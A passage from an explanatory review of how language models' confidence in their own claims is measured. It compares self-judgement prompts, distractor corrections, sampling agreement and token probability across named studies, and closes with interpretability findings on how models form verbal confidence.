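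Dividing by the total can change the order of the claims, unlike a simple rescaling, because each claim has its own total. The new order isn't always better. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked for a percentage instead of using P(True), the correction lowered the AUROC on biographies from 0.75 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.65 to 0.74 for Gemma-3-4B. The ECE fell in both cases, as expected, because the ratings were far too high and the correction only lowers them.

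The AUROC figures pool the claims from all the biographies, so part of the gain for P(True) may come from lower ratings for claims about people the model knows little about. The rise in the last column from 0.07 to 0.44 fits this explanation. The paper doesn't report how well the corrected ratings separate true claims from false ones within a single biography.

On short trivia answers, DINCO separated correct from incorrect answers better than the alternatives. Its AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for P(True) and 0.79 for sampling agreement, which still scored lower than DINCO with 100 samples. DINCO also nearly eliminated saturation, raising the share of pairs with different scores from 0.67 to almost 1.

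The method is much weaker for models that return only text, without token probabilities. For this case, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1 for a list of candidate answers and a percentage for each. On SimpleQA, this version of DINCO had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.75 for sampling agreement alone. As the Djaït example shows, the percentages provide little information when a model assigns 100% to nearly every candidate.

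### Where the correction fails

**The bias may differ between rivals.** Qwen3-8B gave a P(True) of 0.49 to the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Nandini in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*, and 0.07 to the rival claim that she played Chandni. But beam search also produced a copy of this rival with stray asterisks around some words, and the model gave that copy 1.00. The total came to 1.48, so the corrected confidence was 0.33. Without the copy, the total would have been close to 1 and the correction would hardly have changed the rating.

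**The number of distractors affects the result.** If a model gives 0.6 to every possible birth year, five distractors make the total 3.6 and the corrected confidence 0.17. With 29 distractors, the total is 18 and the corrected confidence 0.03, even though the model is equally unable to tell the years apart. Averaging the corrected confidence with sampling agreement reduces the problem, because a guessed year will seldom recur in other samples.

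**Some rival claims are compatible.** "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry" are both true. If the small model that calculates the weights treats them as contradictory, a writer model that correctly gives 0.95 to each will have its confidence corrected to 0.5. Adding the year to the claim would avoid this.

**Some claims have no natural alternatives that contradict them.** One biography of Kang Ji-hwan in the paper yields 26 claims, including "Kang has appeared in television dramas" and "Kang Ji-hwan is dedicated". A claim about a birth year has dozens of obvious alternatives that contradict it, but "Kang has appeared in films" doesn't contradict the claim about television. If the distractors get contradiction weights near 0, the total stays at 1 and the rating stays inflated. The claim's negation can always serve as a distractor, but it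 tests only whether the model accepts both a statement and its opposite.

**Sentences with several claims need too many distractors.** For the sentence that gives Curie's birthplace, birth year and 1903 prize, a distractor could change any of the three details or several at once. If the sentence gives the wrong prize but all five distractors change only the birthplace, a model that has learned that she was born in Warsaw would reject them all, and its rating of the sentence would not be corrected. Wang and Stengel-Eskin avoid this by splitting biographies into atomic claims first.

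The correction also multiplies the number of requests. For the 13 claims in the Danny Faure biography, rating each claim along with five distractors takes 78 ratings instead of 13, plus the requests that generate the distractors. The sampling half of DINCO requires generating five more biographies and comparing each with the 13 claims, which adds 65 comparisons. On short trivia answers, DINCO took 32% more computation than measuring agreement among ten samples. Generating and rating each distractor in one conversation reduced the extra computation to 10%, but the AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.88 to 0.85.

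### Asking without showing the claim

A simpler way to avoid suggesting an answer is to leave it out of the question. A program can ask what year Kang was born, rather than whether he was born in 1980, and compare the reply with the claim. If it asks ten times, the shares of replies giving each year add up to 1 without correction.

Two groups tried versions of this in 2023. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues studied invented book and paper titles. They had each of six models list 1,000 computer science titles, then used a search engine to label each title as real or invented. Almost half of GPT-4's were invented. They tested the models with direct and indirect questions. For the direct question, they asked whether a title existed and scored it by the share of "yes" among ten replies. For the indirect question, they asked in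 three separate sessions who wrote the title, then had the model estimate how far the three lists of names overlapped. The idea for the indirect question came from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw.

The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. For GPT-4 the two approaches performed almost equally, with an AUROC of 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best direct one. Combining them gave the best results for every model, so the direct answers contained some information that the indirect ones lacked.

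An open question can still be leading. "Who wrote this paper?" implies that the paper exists, and the title may suggest an author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, attributed it to the people who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The opposite error also occurred, when a model identified a real title but couldn't name who wrote it.

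Agrawal and colleagues called their method too expensive to be practical and noted that looking titles up in an index would be more accurate. Invented references remain a problem. An audit cited in *MuninAI* (2026) estimated that preprints and journal articles from 2025 contain about 146,000 of them. Some of the newer detection tools listed in *MuninAI* retrieve sources instead of questioning the model.

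Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used open questions to revise long texts. The model writes a draft, plans questions about the facts in it, answers them and rewrites the draft. In one example, the model's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, but the model correctly answers Chicago when asked where she was born.

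The answers were more useful when the model couldn't see its draft. In biographies by Llama 65B, 56% of the facts were supported in the drafts. After revision, the share was 61% if the model could see the draft while answering and 64% if it couldn't. Adding an explicit comparison between each answer and the draft raised the share to 71%. The biographies also got shorter, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. By these averages, unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported ones fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

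Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared open questions with yes-or-no questions that contained the statement being checked. On 55 questions that asked for lists, 22% of the names in the revised answers were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. The difference is small for so few questions. Their stronger claim is that ChatGPT tends to agree with statements in yes-or-no questions whether or not they are true, but they base it on a handful of examples.

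Later tests on long texts have been less favourable to turning claims into questions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. For long texts, it turns each claim into questions and samples several answers. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of this kind with others on biographies written by five models. The best question-based scores reached an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.65, while checking each claim against ten newly sampled biographies reached 0.72 to 0.79. Asking for a confidence rating also did better than the question-based scores.

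But Bouchard and colleagues compared the answers only with one another, not with the claim. If a model writes that Curie's 1903 prize was for chemistry and then answers "physics" six times out of six, this method gives the false claim a perfect score. The test therefore provides little evidence about open questions whose answers a program compares with the claim. *IUQ* (2026) makes that comparison by having the model answer the questions without seeing the passage and then estimate how far its answers contradict the claims. But in the earlier FActScore experiments, Min and colleagues also compared answers with claims and got worse results than with true-or-false questions.

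Both teams blame the questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A question about her profession has other correct answers, such as "comedian" or "writer", while a question about whether she was an actor shows the model the claim again. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) generates five questions per claim and averages the results, which may reduce the effect of a bad question but can't help if every possible question is bad. The distractor method would also fail on this claim, because being a comedian doesn't rule out being an actor. Checking a longer piece of text can solve the problem for open questions. If a sentence lists all of Ryan's professions, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. When Bouchard and colleagues scored whole sentences from the biographies, the question-based methods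 came within 0.05 of the best AUROC for every model, but no method exceeded 0.72.

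## Self-judgement compared with token probability and sampling agreement

Self-judgement takes little compute, so the main reason to prefer another method would be that it finds more errors. Sampling agreement usually does so on biographies. The methods perform more similarly on other long texts, and on short answers, which one does better can depend on measurement details that many papers omit.

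### Is it true, or does another sample support it?

Some versions of sampling agreement use a prompt that could pass for self-judgement. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, samples further answers to the same request and checks each sentence of the first answer against them. In one variant, a language model reads a sample and decides whether it supports the sentence. For the Curie example, such a prompt could read:

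> Sample: (another short life of Marie Curie by the same model)
>
> Sentence: Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903.
>
> Does the sample support the sentence? Go by the sample alone, not by what you know. Answer yes or no.

This is a reading task. If the sample puts the chemistry prize in 1903, the right answer is "yes", even if the model has learned the true date. The score is the share of samples for which the answer is "yes". A different model can do the task because it requires no knowledge of Curie, but if that model knows about her, its knowledge may influence its answer.

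The two questions should give different results for some kinds of claim:

| Claim | "Is it true?" | "Does another sample support it?" |
|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact that most samples mention | High | High |
| A true detail that few samples mention | High | Low |
| A guess | Low, unless the model is suggestible | Low |
| A false belief | High | High |

### The Atomic Calibration study

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared the two approaches on claims from long answers. Seven Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models wrote biographies of 500 people, answers to 1,140 LongFact questions, and texts about the subjects of WildHallucinations. GPT-4o split the texts into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The researchers inspected 30 samples by hand and estimated this procedure's error rate at 6.4%.

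They tested three self-judgement prompts. The first showed the claim alone and read P(True). The second added the topic of the text, with an instruction not to use it as evidence. The third also gave the topic but asked for a rating from 0 to 10. For sampling agreement, each model wrote 20 more answers, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged whether each one supported the claim. One score was the share of all samples that supported it. The other left out samples that didn't mention the claim:

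score = supporting samples / (supporting samples + conflicting samples)

These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Biographies: ECE | AUROC | LongFact: ECE | AUROC | WildHallucinations: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), claim alone | 0.326 | 0.745 | 0.143 | 0.698 | 0.192 | 0.793 |
| P(True), with topic | 0.355 | 0.745 | 0.119 | 0.744 | 0.125 | 0.835 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.268 | 0.711 | 0.035 | 0.669 | 0.053 | 0.798 |
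| Share of samples in support | 0.100 | 0.831 | 0.085 | 0.773 | 0.111 | 0.820 |
| Support against conflict | 0.374 | 0.642 | 0.126 | 0.585 | 0.219 | 0.654 |

The share of supporting samples best separated true claims from false ones on biographies and LongFact, while P(True) with the topic did slightly better on WildHallucinations. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, the share of supporting samples had the highest AUROC on all three datasets.

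The second sampling score did badly because it leaves out samples that don't mention the claim. If a model invents an award that two samples repeat and eighteen never mention, the first score is 0.1 and the second is 1. Fabricated details often get a high second score this way, because samples that don't repeat them usually don't contradict them either.

Naming the topic never lowered the AUROC of P(True) in the three small models. It made no difference for Llama and Qwen on biographies, perhaps because biography claims usually name their subject already. On LongFact, it raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.666 to 0.753.

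Giving the same rating to every claim could have matched the rating prompt's low ECE of 0.035 on LongFact. The second sampling score had an ECE of 0.126 and a Brier score of 0.131 there, which is what a method that nearly always gives 1 would get if about 13% of the claims were false. Then rating every claim 0.87 would produce an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.11. The rating prompt's Brier score was 0.12.

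### Larger models, later claims and whole answers

The researchers also compared the rating prompt with the share of supporting samples in larger models. These are the AUROC figures for the smallest and largest Llama and Qwen models:

| Model | Biographies: samples | Rating | LongFact: samples | Rating | WildHallucinations: samples | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.831 | 0.711 | 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.820 | 0.798 |
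| Llama 3 70B | 0.825 | 0.732 | 0.737 | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.838 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.825 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.834 | 0.716 | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.777 | 0.792 |

On LongFact and WildHallucinations, a single rating from either large model separated true from false claims slightly better than sampling twenty extra answers did, and it had a lower ECE. On biographies, sampling was better for these models by about 0.1. For the two medium-sized models, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen2 57B, sampling was better on all three datasets.

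Ratings improved with model size, but that explains only part of the change. The AUROC of sampling also fell on LongFact and WildHallucinations as the models grew. Each model judged its own texts, so the large models may have written fewer of the errors that sampling detects easily. A ranking of the methods on a 7-billion-parameter model does not reliably predict their ranking on a model ten times the size.

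Scores also varied with a claim's position in the text. The researchers divided each text into five parts and averaged the scores in each. All three self-judgement prompts gave lower scores as the text went on. Sampling agreement was lowest in the middle, probably because models open and close with general statements such as "she made a significant impact in her field", which recur in most samples. The career details in between differ from sample to sample. A true detail can therefore get a low agreement score simply because such details belong in the middle of a biography.

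The scores looked better for whole answers than for individual claims. When the researchers averaged over the claims in each answer, the ECE of Mistral's P(True) with topic on biographies fell from 0.248 to 0.083 and its Brier score from 0.260 to 0.034. Averaging alone can produce such gains, and they don't help anyone find a false claim. Rating claims separately did help to rank whole answers. For Llama-3-8B on biographies, the average of the claim ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the answer's share of true claims, compared with 0.41 for a single rating of the whole answer.

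### Newer comparisons

Zhao and colleagues also ran sampling methods on their claims from long texts by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. The AUROC ranges below cover both models and both datasets:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one claim at a time | 0.64–0.68 |
| P(True) from ten verdicts | 0.72–0.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.61–0.65 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted to claims | 0.78–0.85 |
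| SeSE | 0.81–0.86 |

Here both kinds of self-judgement beat SelfCheckGPT but lose to more elaborate sampling methods. SeSE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, builds a network linking each claim to the sampled answers that imply it, then measures how hard the claim is to reach by a random walk. It treats claims in densely connected regions as certain and claims at the edge as doubtful. Unlike a simple count of supporting answers, this measure reflects how those answers relate to the other claims.

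SelfCheckGPT's result was weak, while the share of supporting samples scored 0.77 to 0.84 with small models in the Atomic Calibration study. The two methods rest on the same idea, but the studies used different models, different numbers of samples (10 and 20) and different readers. Bouchard and colleagues' results for biography claims lie in between. "Sampling agreement" evidently covers methods too varied to share one place in a ranking.

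The strongest result against self-judgement comes from *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, which analysed 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to seven sets of science and mathematics questions. The responses were long, averaging 2,403 tokens on the hardest set, but the researchers scored only the final answer, so the results don't concern individual sentences. Agreement among ten samples was well calibrated, but stated confidence and P(True) were not. The ratings of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models did track correctness somewhat better on the two hardest sets. The researchers chose methods by calibration, not AUROC.

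The winning method was also closer to self-judgement than its name suggests. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers showed the model one option at a time, had it reason about whether that option was correct, and counted how many of ten runs reached the same verdict. This amounts to asking a true-or-false question ten times, except that the model had not written the option. The experiment can therefore be read as comparing one quick verdict with ten reasoned ones.

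The same study included claim-conditioned probability, a method based on token probability. At each position, the method groups the likely next tokens by whether they would preserve or contradict the meaning, so that differences in wording matter less. It then multiplies the results over the whole response, which drove nearly all scores towards zero. For example, a response of 2,403 tokens would score 0.09 even if each token scored 0.999.

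### Where self-judgement wins

Self-judgement works best when the question has one right answer and the model is strong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 methods on short answers from five models, using 539 questions, each in three versions. One version had a single correct answer, one accepted any of several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one was too vague to answer. The paper scored each method by how well it ranked the answers for rejection, with 0 for random order and 1 for perfect order.

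On single-answer questions, stated confidence scored 0.61. The only method that scored higher, at 0.64, combined token probabilities with the meanings of sampled answers. Stated confidence worked much better with a stronger model, scoring 0.86 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

When several answers were acceptable, every method got worse on average. Stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.61 to 0.26, the lowest score of all 16 methods. A drop is expected for sampling and token probability, because if N answers are equally good and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each gets 1/N, and a correct answer looks like a guess. Asking the model directly should avoid this problem, since the right reply to "Is this a correct answer?" doesn't depend on how many other correct answers exist. Stated confidence remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but collapsed for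 Llama-3.3-70B, so only some models seem able to benefit from this theoretical advantage. Having several acceptable answers also matters for long texts such as biographies, where the writer can choose among many true details.

Self-judgement also tends to beat plain token probability on short statements in post-trained models. Mahaut and colleagues tested both methods on 13,600 such statements. The average log probability of a statement's tokens separated true from false better than chance, but prompts did better than token probability in the instruction-tuned models and worse in the base models. Mahaut and colleagues recommend using a stated rating or the probability of "Yes" with an instruction-tuned model whose weights are not accessible.

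### The same answers under different prompts

Comparisons with token probability have a further complication. The probability of an answer depends on the text before it, and researchers have to choose that text. Kim and Kang measured how much the choice matters. They used the same five models and four sets of short questions as in their tests with supplied answers, but here each model rated its own answer. They kept the answers, the stated probabilities and the truth labels fixed, and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probability:

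| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question; the reply begins "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess; the reply begins "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original request for a guess and a probability; the reply begins "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 under every prompt, which was higher than token probability's under the first two prompts and lower under the last two. Most of the change in token probability's AUROC came from the instruction to answer briefly. Without that instruction, a chat model would probably begin with a full sentence, which makes a bare "Paris" improbable whether or not it is correct.

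Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, switching from the first prompt to the last changed the difference in ECE between the two signals by 0.287 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.304 under the first prompt. For AUROC, the change was 0.189 and the original difference was 0.145. The choice of prompt therefore mattered about as much as the choice of signal. On each measure, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, with statistical support under both prompts.

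The shift always favoured token probability on AUROC, but on ECE it went in both directions, depending on how often the model was right. A token score that averages 0.73 may be well calibrated for a model that answers 70% of the questions correctly but not for one that answers 15% correctly, and the reverse is true of a score that averages 0.15.

For long texts, a splitter rewrites the model's sentences as atomic claims, so the model never produced the claims in that form. Anyone who wants a claim's token probability must therefore choose a prompt to compute it under, and the probability depends on that choice.

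### Why published rankings conflict

Papers disagree about the best signal partly because they use different prompts and partly because they use the same name for different things. Tian and colleagues reported that stated confidence was better calibrated than "label probability", but they had no access to token probabilities, so they used how often an answer appeared among ten samples. Their result therefore compares stated confidence with sampling agreement.

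Which method does best can also depend on the measure. In the Atomic Calibration study, the rating prompt had the best ECE but the second-worst AUROC of the five methods tested with Llama-3-8B on LongFact. The result can also depend on the rule for what counts as correct. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, fewer answers counted as correct, and the ECE difference shifted in favour of token probability by 0.181 under their first prompt but only 0.005 under their last.

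Readers often can't trace such effects. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published studies, which used fifteen methods based on probabilities or samples. For four of the fifteen, the prompt and the position of the answer had to be inferred, and only seven came with code. They recommend reporting:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer | An answer scores higher under the prompt that produced it |
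| That the token score and the truth label refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead lowered the average by 0.458 under the last prompt |
| The full prompt for reading the token score, with chat template and position of the answer | It moved the ECE difference by 0.287 |
| How the token probabilities are combined | It moved the ECE difference by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| The rule for correctness and the answer format | The rule moved the ECE difference by up to 0.181 |
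| A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | ECE depends on the share of correct answers |
| The method and bins used for ECE | Other methods moved the difference by up to 0.027 |
| Intervals for the difference between signals | Some apparent winners are noise |
| The source and exact wording of any answer supplied for rating | Two correct forms of an answer can get different ratings |

For claims from long texts, the last item would include the splitter, since it determines the wording.

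The same sensitivity makes thresholds hard to reuse. A rule that flags every answer with a token score below 0.5 would flag most answers under Kim and Kang's first prompt, where the average score is 0.149, and far fewer of the same answers under the last, where it is 0.732. Rescaling the scores doesn't solve this, because the prompt also changes how the answers rank. Kim and Kang fitted a correction under one prompt and applied it under the other. In all 20 combinations, the Brier score was worse than with a correction fitted under the prompt being used. One type of correction raised the Brier score by an average of 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other, from 0.196 and 0.170 with properly fitted corrections.

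A threshold also fails to transfer between sources of text. Under the last prompt, answers that the same model had written in response to a different instruction scored 0.187 lower on average. Kim and Kang advise setting a threshold with the same prompt and source of answers that the system will use. P(True) is also a token probability, so their advice presumably applies to it.

### The argument from shared error

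Better measurement can't remove one suspicion about self-judgement, which is that a model can't correct what it has wrong. The argument has three premises:

1. The same network writes the sentence and judges it, so the judge has learned no fact that the writer hadn't.
2. Some false sentences state what the model believes. It would give the same false answer to a direct question.
3. When a model judges a claim, it gives a high rating to one that agrees with its belief.

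The model will therefore write such a sentence and then judge it true. If it has learned the false claim that Marie Curie discovered radioactivity, rewording the prompt won't reliably lower its rating of the sentence. Kim and Kang's tests with supplied answers support the third premise, since the models rated their own wrong answers about as highly as the correct ones.

The conclusion covers only errors of belief, so its force depends on how common they are. Suppose that a share b of the false claims are false beliefs and that the model rates them just as it rates true claims. Even if it recognises every other false claim, half of the credit for the first group is lost:

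AUROC = (1 − b) × 1 + b × 0.5 = 1 − b/2

On this simple model, an AUROC of 0.83 means at most 34% of the false claims are false beliefs of this kind. The actual share could be much lower, because language models also misjudge claims for other reasons.

Defenders of self-judgement can accept the first premise and reply that a model may use information when judging a sentence that it had but didn't use when writing it. The model generates "Chemistry" before "in 1903", but when it judges the finished sentence, it has both the prize and the year in its input. In experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues, a model made this kind of error when it listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, and a separate question was enough to correct it.

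Self-judgement can add information to sampling agreement, which it would not do if it only repeated what a model tends to write. Atomic Calibration averaged the two scores for Llama-3-8B on WildHallucinations and reached an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.820 for sampling alone and 0.798 for the rating alone. Prompts also seem to leave some information unused. Mahaut and colleagues trained a small network on 54,000 labelled statements to predict truth from a model's internal activity. It separated true from false statements better than the prompts did in almost every model, usually by a wide margin. The models have therefore learned enough to detect some of the errors that a prompt misses. However, the small network learned from labels, and it became less accurate on statements from another dataset.

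None of this helps when a model has learned something false, and sampling agreement has the same limit because the same network writes every sample. If a model has firmly learned that Curie discovered radioactivity, the claim will appear in all ten biographies and score 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* lists such repeated errors among the conditions that undermine its preferred method, although the researchers saw no sign that they were systematic on their tasks. Sampling agreement is good at detecting guesses. That may be why it performs best on biographies, which contain many dates and posts that a model can only guess for an obscure person.

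Looking up evidence avoids the limit because it makes the first premise false. A retrieved document can contain a fact that the model never learned or learned wrongly. In the FActScore experiments, ChatGPT found far more of the unsupported claims in its own biographies when it could read Wikipedia passages. The comparison favours lookup, because the annotators also used Wikipedia to label the claims. Lookup can still fail when the source is wrong or lacks the fact, or when the model misreads it, but these failures don't have to fall on the same claims that the model gets wrong without lookup.

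### Combining the signals

Two signals with different weaknesses may do better together. The simplest combination is a weighted average of a self-judgement A and a sampling score B:

C = αA + (1 − α)B

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* points out that with equal weights, scores of 0 and 1 average to the same 0.5 as scores of 0.4 and 0.6, although the first pair disagrees completely. The researchers propose shifting the weight according to the difference d = B − A, so that α becomes α + γd, where γ is a small constant. Substituting this into the average gives

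C′ = C − γd²

The adjustment thus penalizes disagreement. With γ = 0.1, the first pair's score drops to 0.4 and the second's stays at 0.496. A second method multiplies C by 1 − k|d|, which also lowers the score when the signals disagree.

For Llama-3-8B, these were the results of combining the rating prompt with the share of supporting samples:

| Score | Biographies: AUROC | LongFact: AUROC | WildHallucinations: AUROC |
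|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.711 | 0.669 | 0.798 |
| Samples | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.820 |
| Weighted average | 0.844 | 0.799 | 0.870 |
| With shifted weight | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.883 |

Most of the gain came from the plain average. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, the penalties changed the average's AUROC by less than 0.01 in either direction. They sometimes improved calibration considerably. For example, the shifted weight cut Mistral's ECE on WildHallucinations from 0.123 to 0.065. The researchers tuned the constants on separate labelled data, and a user would need such data too. Combining two self-judgement prompts did not improve results, since their scores tend to rise and fall together.

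Asking the model to judge its answers adds little time for anyone who already samples. Sampling took 1.3 hours for every 500 answers, and the self-judgement prompts took half an hour. A system that uses only the prompts would take more than three times as long if it added sampling.

Filtering by score also made the texts more accurate. Withholding the tenth of Llama-3-8B's biographies with the lowest combined scores raised the average share of true claims from 0.475 to 0.528. Using semantic entropy instead, computed for whole answers, raised it only to 0.485. The researchers also had Qwen2-7B write five answers, kept only the claims with high scores and asked a language model to join them into a new text. This raised the share of true claims from 0.502 to 0.575.

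Self-judgement isn't always worth including when signals are combined. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) combined three signals for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard multiple-choice questions in medicine and science. The first was a separate judging model's estimate of whether the right answer was within reach at all. For the second, they converted overlapping 30-word passages of the reasoning text into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then measured how close the next-to-last passage was to each possible answer. The third was stated confidence.

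With four samples, the combination had a median AUROC of 0.78, against 0.71 for agreement among eight samples, which used similar total compute. Part of that gain may come from the judging model's own knowledge and from fitting the combination to labelled questions. In a wider test with 18 pairings of question set and models, the first signal added information in all 18 and the second in 16. Stated confidence added information beyond the other two in only 6.

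## What the model represents internally, and what training changes

A model may rate a false sentence 9 out of 10 because it lacks the knowledge to do better, in which case only outside evidence will help. Or it may have information that counts against the sentence but fail to use it in the rating, which better prompts or further training could fix.

To tell the two apart, researchers look inside the model. At every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene by changing the activations at a chosen token and layer, then check whether the rating changes.

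### Information that the rating leaves out

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the small open model Gemma 3 4B answered 1,000 trivia questions and stated a percentage confidence with each answer. Nearly 98% of the ratings were close to the maximum, and their AUROC was 0.55. Linear probes trained on other questions reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token they read, and the best one read a middle layer at the last token of the answer. The model therefore had much information about its errors that its ratings did not convey. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from 2,000 labelled answers, while the model had no examples of what a rating of 60% should mean.

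The certainty a model expresses can also depend on the answer format. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave the open model Qwen3-4B 450 short logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a pencil is in one of three boxes, the story rules out one or two of them, and the question is whether the pencil is in the blue box. If the story leaves two boxes open, the model should express doubt. Depending on the format, it could do so by choosing a word such as "might", answering "I don't know", or giving a number below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. When the puzzle couldn't be decided, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% in numbers.

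Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for features, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool extracts from the network. They found 20 that drive expressions of doubt and strengthened them in the cases the model had got wrong:

| Format | Errors | Corrected by stronger doubt features |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Number from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

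The numbers barely changed because the model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 in these cases. When the model had correctly hedged, suppressing the same features removed the hedging completely, whereas suppressing the main certainty features didn't change answers the model had given with certainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model expresses certainty by default and that a small set of features has to override this.

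Part of the 80% may come from the prompt, which had the model rate its confidence "about the answer to the yes/no question" without answering first. A model that correctly saw that the question was undecidable could reply 5 to mean it was sure of its undecidability. The puzzles also contain all the relevant facts, so they test whether a model reports that a short story leaves a question open, not whether it can tell which sentences of a biography it made up.

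### When the model forms its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model works out its confidence when a prompt asks for it, or earlier, while processing the answer. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by a request to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model processes text from left to right, so any confidence present in its activations at the line break must have formed before it processed the request.

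Several interventions suggest that the confidence is indeed there:

- **Steering.** The researchers took the average activations for 25 correct answers with the highest ratings and subtracted the average for 25 correct answers with the lowest. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's rating of other answers, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35.
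- **Patching.** Replacing the tokens of the answer with an average over other answers pushed confidence down to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of it back.
- **Swapping.** Activations copied from the line break of a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, although its question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised the rating.
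- **Blocking.** With a shorter prompt, the researchers stopped the final colon from drawing on chosen earlier tokens. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%.

Steering, patching and swapping had almost no effect at the token after the line break. So the model seems to compute its confidence around the end of the answer, store it and retrieve it later. Kumaran and colleagues consider this the main route in their experiments but not necessarily the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering, the confidence information was spread across the reasoning, and overwriting the line break alone did not disrupt the rating.

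They also measured how well token probability explained the ratings. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the mean and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. The activations at the line break explained another 38%. The ratings therefore reflect more than token probability, but they separated right from wrong answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The additional 38% could reflect how familiar a name looks as well as whether the answer is true.

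*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* adds that models act on whatever the rating expresses. In multiple-choice tests of GPT-4o and three open models, the rating helped predict which questions a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. The rating was again worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper calls both signals "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state.

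In the line-break experiments, the model read its answer in a prompt, much as it would read a finished sentence quoted back to it, so it may also store a confidence at the end of a quoted sentence. But the answers were usually only a few tokens long, so the experiments don't show whether one wrong year in a sentence with three claims would lower that confidence, or whether the model stores anything for each claim separately.

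### Components that inflate the rating

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao and colleagues searched for the parts of the network that raise ratings. They tested two open models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on three sets of short questions. They selected cases where the model rated a wrong answer highly but gave a lower rating when they substituted the correct answer. Then they estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference between the two ratings.

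A small part of the network accounted for most of the preference for high ratings. In the Qwen model, 3,000 of 527,743 connections were enough to reproduce most of it, and removing them eliminated 75% to 79% of it. The important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across all three sets of questions. They overlapped little with the components that retrieve the answer. The two top-ten lists had a similarity of 0.18, where 1 means identical. This suggests a failure of reporting, in which a part of the network mostly separate from factual recall produces a high number by default.

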